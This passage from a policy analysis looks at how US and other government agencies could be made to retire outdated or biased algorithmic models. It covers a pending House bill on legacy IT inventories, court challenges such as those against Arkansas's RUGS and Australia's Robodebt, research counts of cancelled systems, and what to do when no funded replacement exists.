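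| 1 year | Each agency's chief information officer lists its legacy systems |
| 2 years | Each agency includes a modernization plan in its IT strategy, covering the next five years |
| 3 years | GAO reports on how the law is working |
| 6 years | The law expires; the second inventory is due by the same day |

The bill would require agencies to write a new plan every five years. The second plan would be due in year seven, after the law expires, so each agency would have to write only one.

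The bill would require an agency to name its priority systems and the steps it plans to take, but sets no deadline for retiring any system. It also includes no penalty, authorizes no new money and exempts national security systems. Its most useful provision for auditors would let an inspector general, GAO or a congressional committee demand the inventory, which might include each system's last update and expected retirement date.

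The bill does not mention AI. It takes its definition of a legacy system from an earlier law, which covers outdated or obsolete information technology systems, and leaves the detailed criteria to OMB. The claims model could count as outdated because its maker has released a better version, but it is only one part of a system, and the other parts may be new. If OMB used GAO's criteria for legacy systems, a model from 2024 could easily count as modern. OMB would probably have to name AI models for the bill to cover them.

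Even then, the inventories could miss some models and list others late. A hosted version that lasts 18 months could enter and leave service between two inventories. A self-hosted model might stay in use longer, but if the agency installed it just after the first inventory, Congress might not learn of it for five years. An amendment could fix both the definition and the timetable by adding outdated model versions to the definition and requiring agencies to list them every year. OMB could do the same without a statute by adding the model's version and end date to its AI inventory template.

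H.R. 8408 is unlikely to become law. MeriTalk (2026) found no matching bill in the Senate. PolicySoup's tracker page, *H.R. 8408 (119th)*, showed the bill still with the House oversight committee in June, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. A similar bill in the previous U.S. Congress got through a Senate committee but did not become law. An auditor who wants a particular model retired should not wait for this bill.

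### When a court ends a system

A regulator can issue an order without waiting for a new law, but it has to know about the flaw. British officials did not tell their regulator about the bias in police face matching for more than a year. US federal agencies have no such regulator, so a lawsuit may be the only way to force an agency to stop using a flawed model.

In Arkansas, a lawsuit ended the use of RUGS, an algorithm the state used to decide how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Many disabled people lost hours they relied on, and nobody in the state government could explain one recipient's cut. That recipient asked officials to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessments. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), officials resisted, and Arkansas dropped RUGS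 only after three years, once a state court had invalidated it. Recipients, their lawyers and journalists had all campaigned against it.

Winning individual appeals may not be enough, because an agency can correct one claimant's case and keep using the model for everyone else. Australians successfully challenged welfare debts under Robodebt, an automated scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, but the scheme continued until broader court cases helped end it.

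A court also looks at whether the agency broke the law, so it may have no grounds to stop a model that is merely old or less accurate than its successor. The claims model would be easier to challenge because the agency knows that the model delays claims in Spanish more often than claims in English. An auditor can help by publishing the error rate for each group and when the agency learned of it, information that claimants' lawyers could not easily get themselves.

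### Why agencies have abandoned algorithms

The largest count of automated systems that governments have paused or cancelled is in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. The researchers found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people.

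Agencies had already put 31 of the 61 systems into use. Another nine ended after a pilot and three during development, while 18 were bans or moratoriums in advance, mostly on facial recognition. More than one reason could apply to the same system:

| Reason for stopping | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
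| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were the most common reason for ending it, which is encouraging for auditors because a side-by-side test produces evidence on that question. Official reviews played a part in only 12 cases, almost all of which also drew critical press coverage. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

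These counts probably overstate the influence of the press, because the researchers found many of the systems through news reports. They could easily have missed an agency that quietly dropped a useless tool. The study also covers only systems that stopped, so it can't show how often a protest or a bad review fails to stop one.

Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms run by governments and companies. The owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the rest were still in use. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 60% doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed in general. Comparing the cases helped them identify what made abandonment easier or harder, including how visible the criticism was and what rules applied. In their account, critics first discover a problem, then gather evidence, publicize it and confront the owner, who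 decides whether to end the system. Campaigns often go back and repeat earlier steps. Some algorithms were abandoned within hours of somebody finding the harm, and others lasted for years.

Neither study covers replacing one model version with the next. That should be easier than ending a whole system, because the agency keeps its tool and its managers don't have to admit that the project was a mistake. But an outdated version may also attract less attention. Protesters can demand the end of an algorithm that cuts people's care, but few will learn that a claims office runs a model from 2024. The pressure to replace it may have to come from the auditor's finding instead of a public campaign, as in other cases.

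### Agencies without a funded replacement

Forcing an agency to retire a system can punish it for a funding shortage that Congress caused. H.R. 8408 would require plans without funding them. CGI (2026), a contractor that sells modernization work, argues that maintenance funding is reliable, while replacement funding depends on political support that rarely lasts. It adds that officials take more visible blame for a failed replacement than for keeping the old system another year. CGI would gain from more spending, but GAO's audits also describe replacements that stalled when priorities changed.

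Replacements can also cost far more than an agency expected. The ceiling on VA's contract with Oracle for new health records nearly tripled to $27 billion (Will, 2026, *Dems demand answers on EHRM contract rise as VA says lawmakers knew*). VA said it had told Congress the estimated total the year before. An order to switch off the old records system by a fixed date would have been reckless. Such an order would also be reckless for the Agriculture Department's old payroll system, because hundreds of thousands of federal employees depend on it for their pay. The modernization fund is spending $52.3 million to replace that system.

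The objection is much weaker for most AI models, because staff can often take the work back. When the Dutch probation service paused OxRec, it had no replacement, and its officers went on assessing people by their usual method, with a colleague checking the result. If the benefits agency receives 10,000 paper claims a month and a clerk needs one minute to sort each, the work takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. That is a real burden for a small office, but the office can estimate it in advance, and it ends when a new model passes its tests.

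The modernization fund may not suit this kind of replacement. A fairer model that costs the same to run produces no savings to repay the fund with, so the agency would have to pay for it from its ordinary budget.

An order to retire a model should let the agency choose between installing a tested replacement and giving the work to staff. An agency that can do neither without stopping people's benefits should get a short exemption with an end date. During the exemption, a second clerk should check the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. If the agency says it can't afford the second clerk, the auditor can tell Congress what the clerk would cost and how many claims will be late without one.
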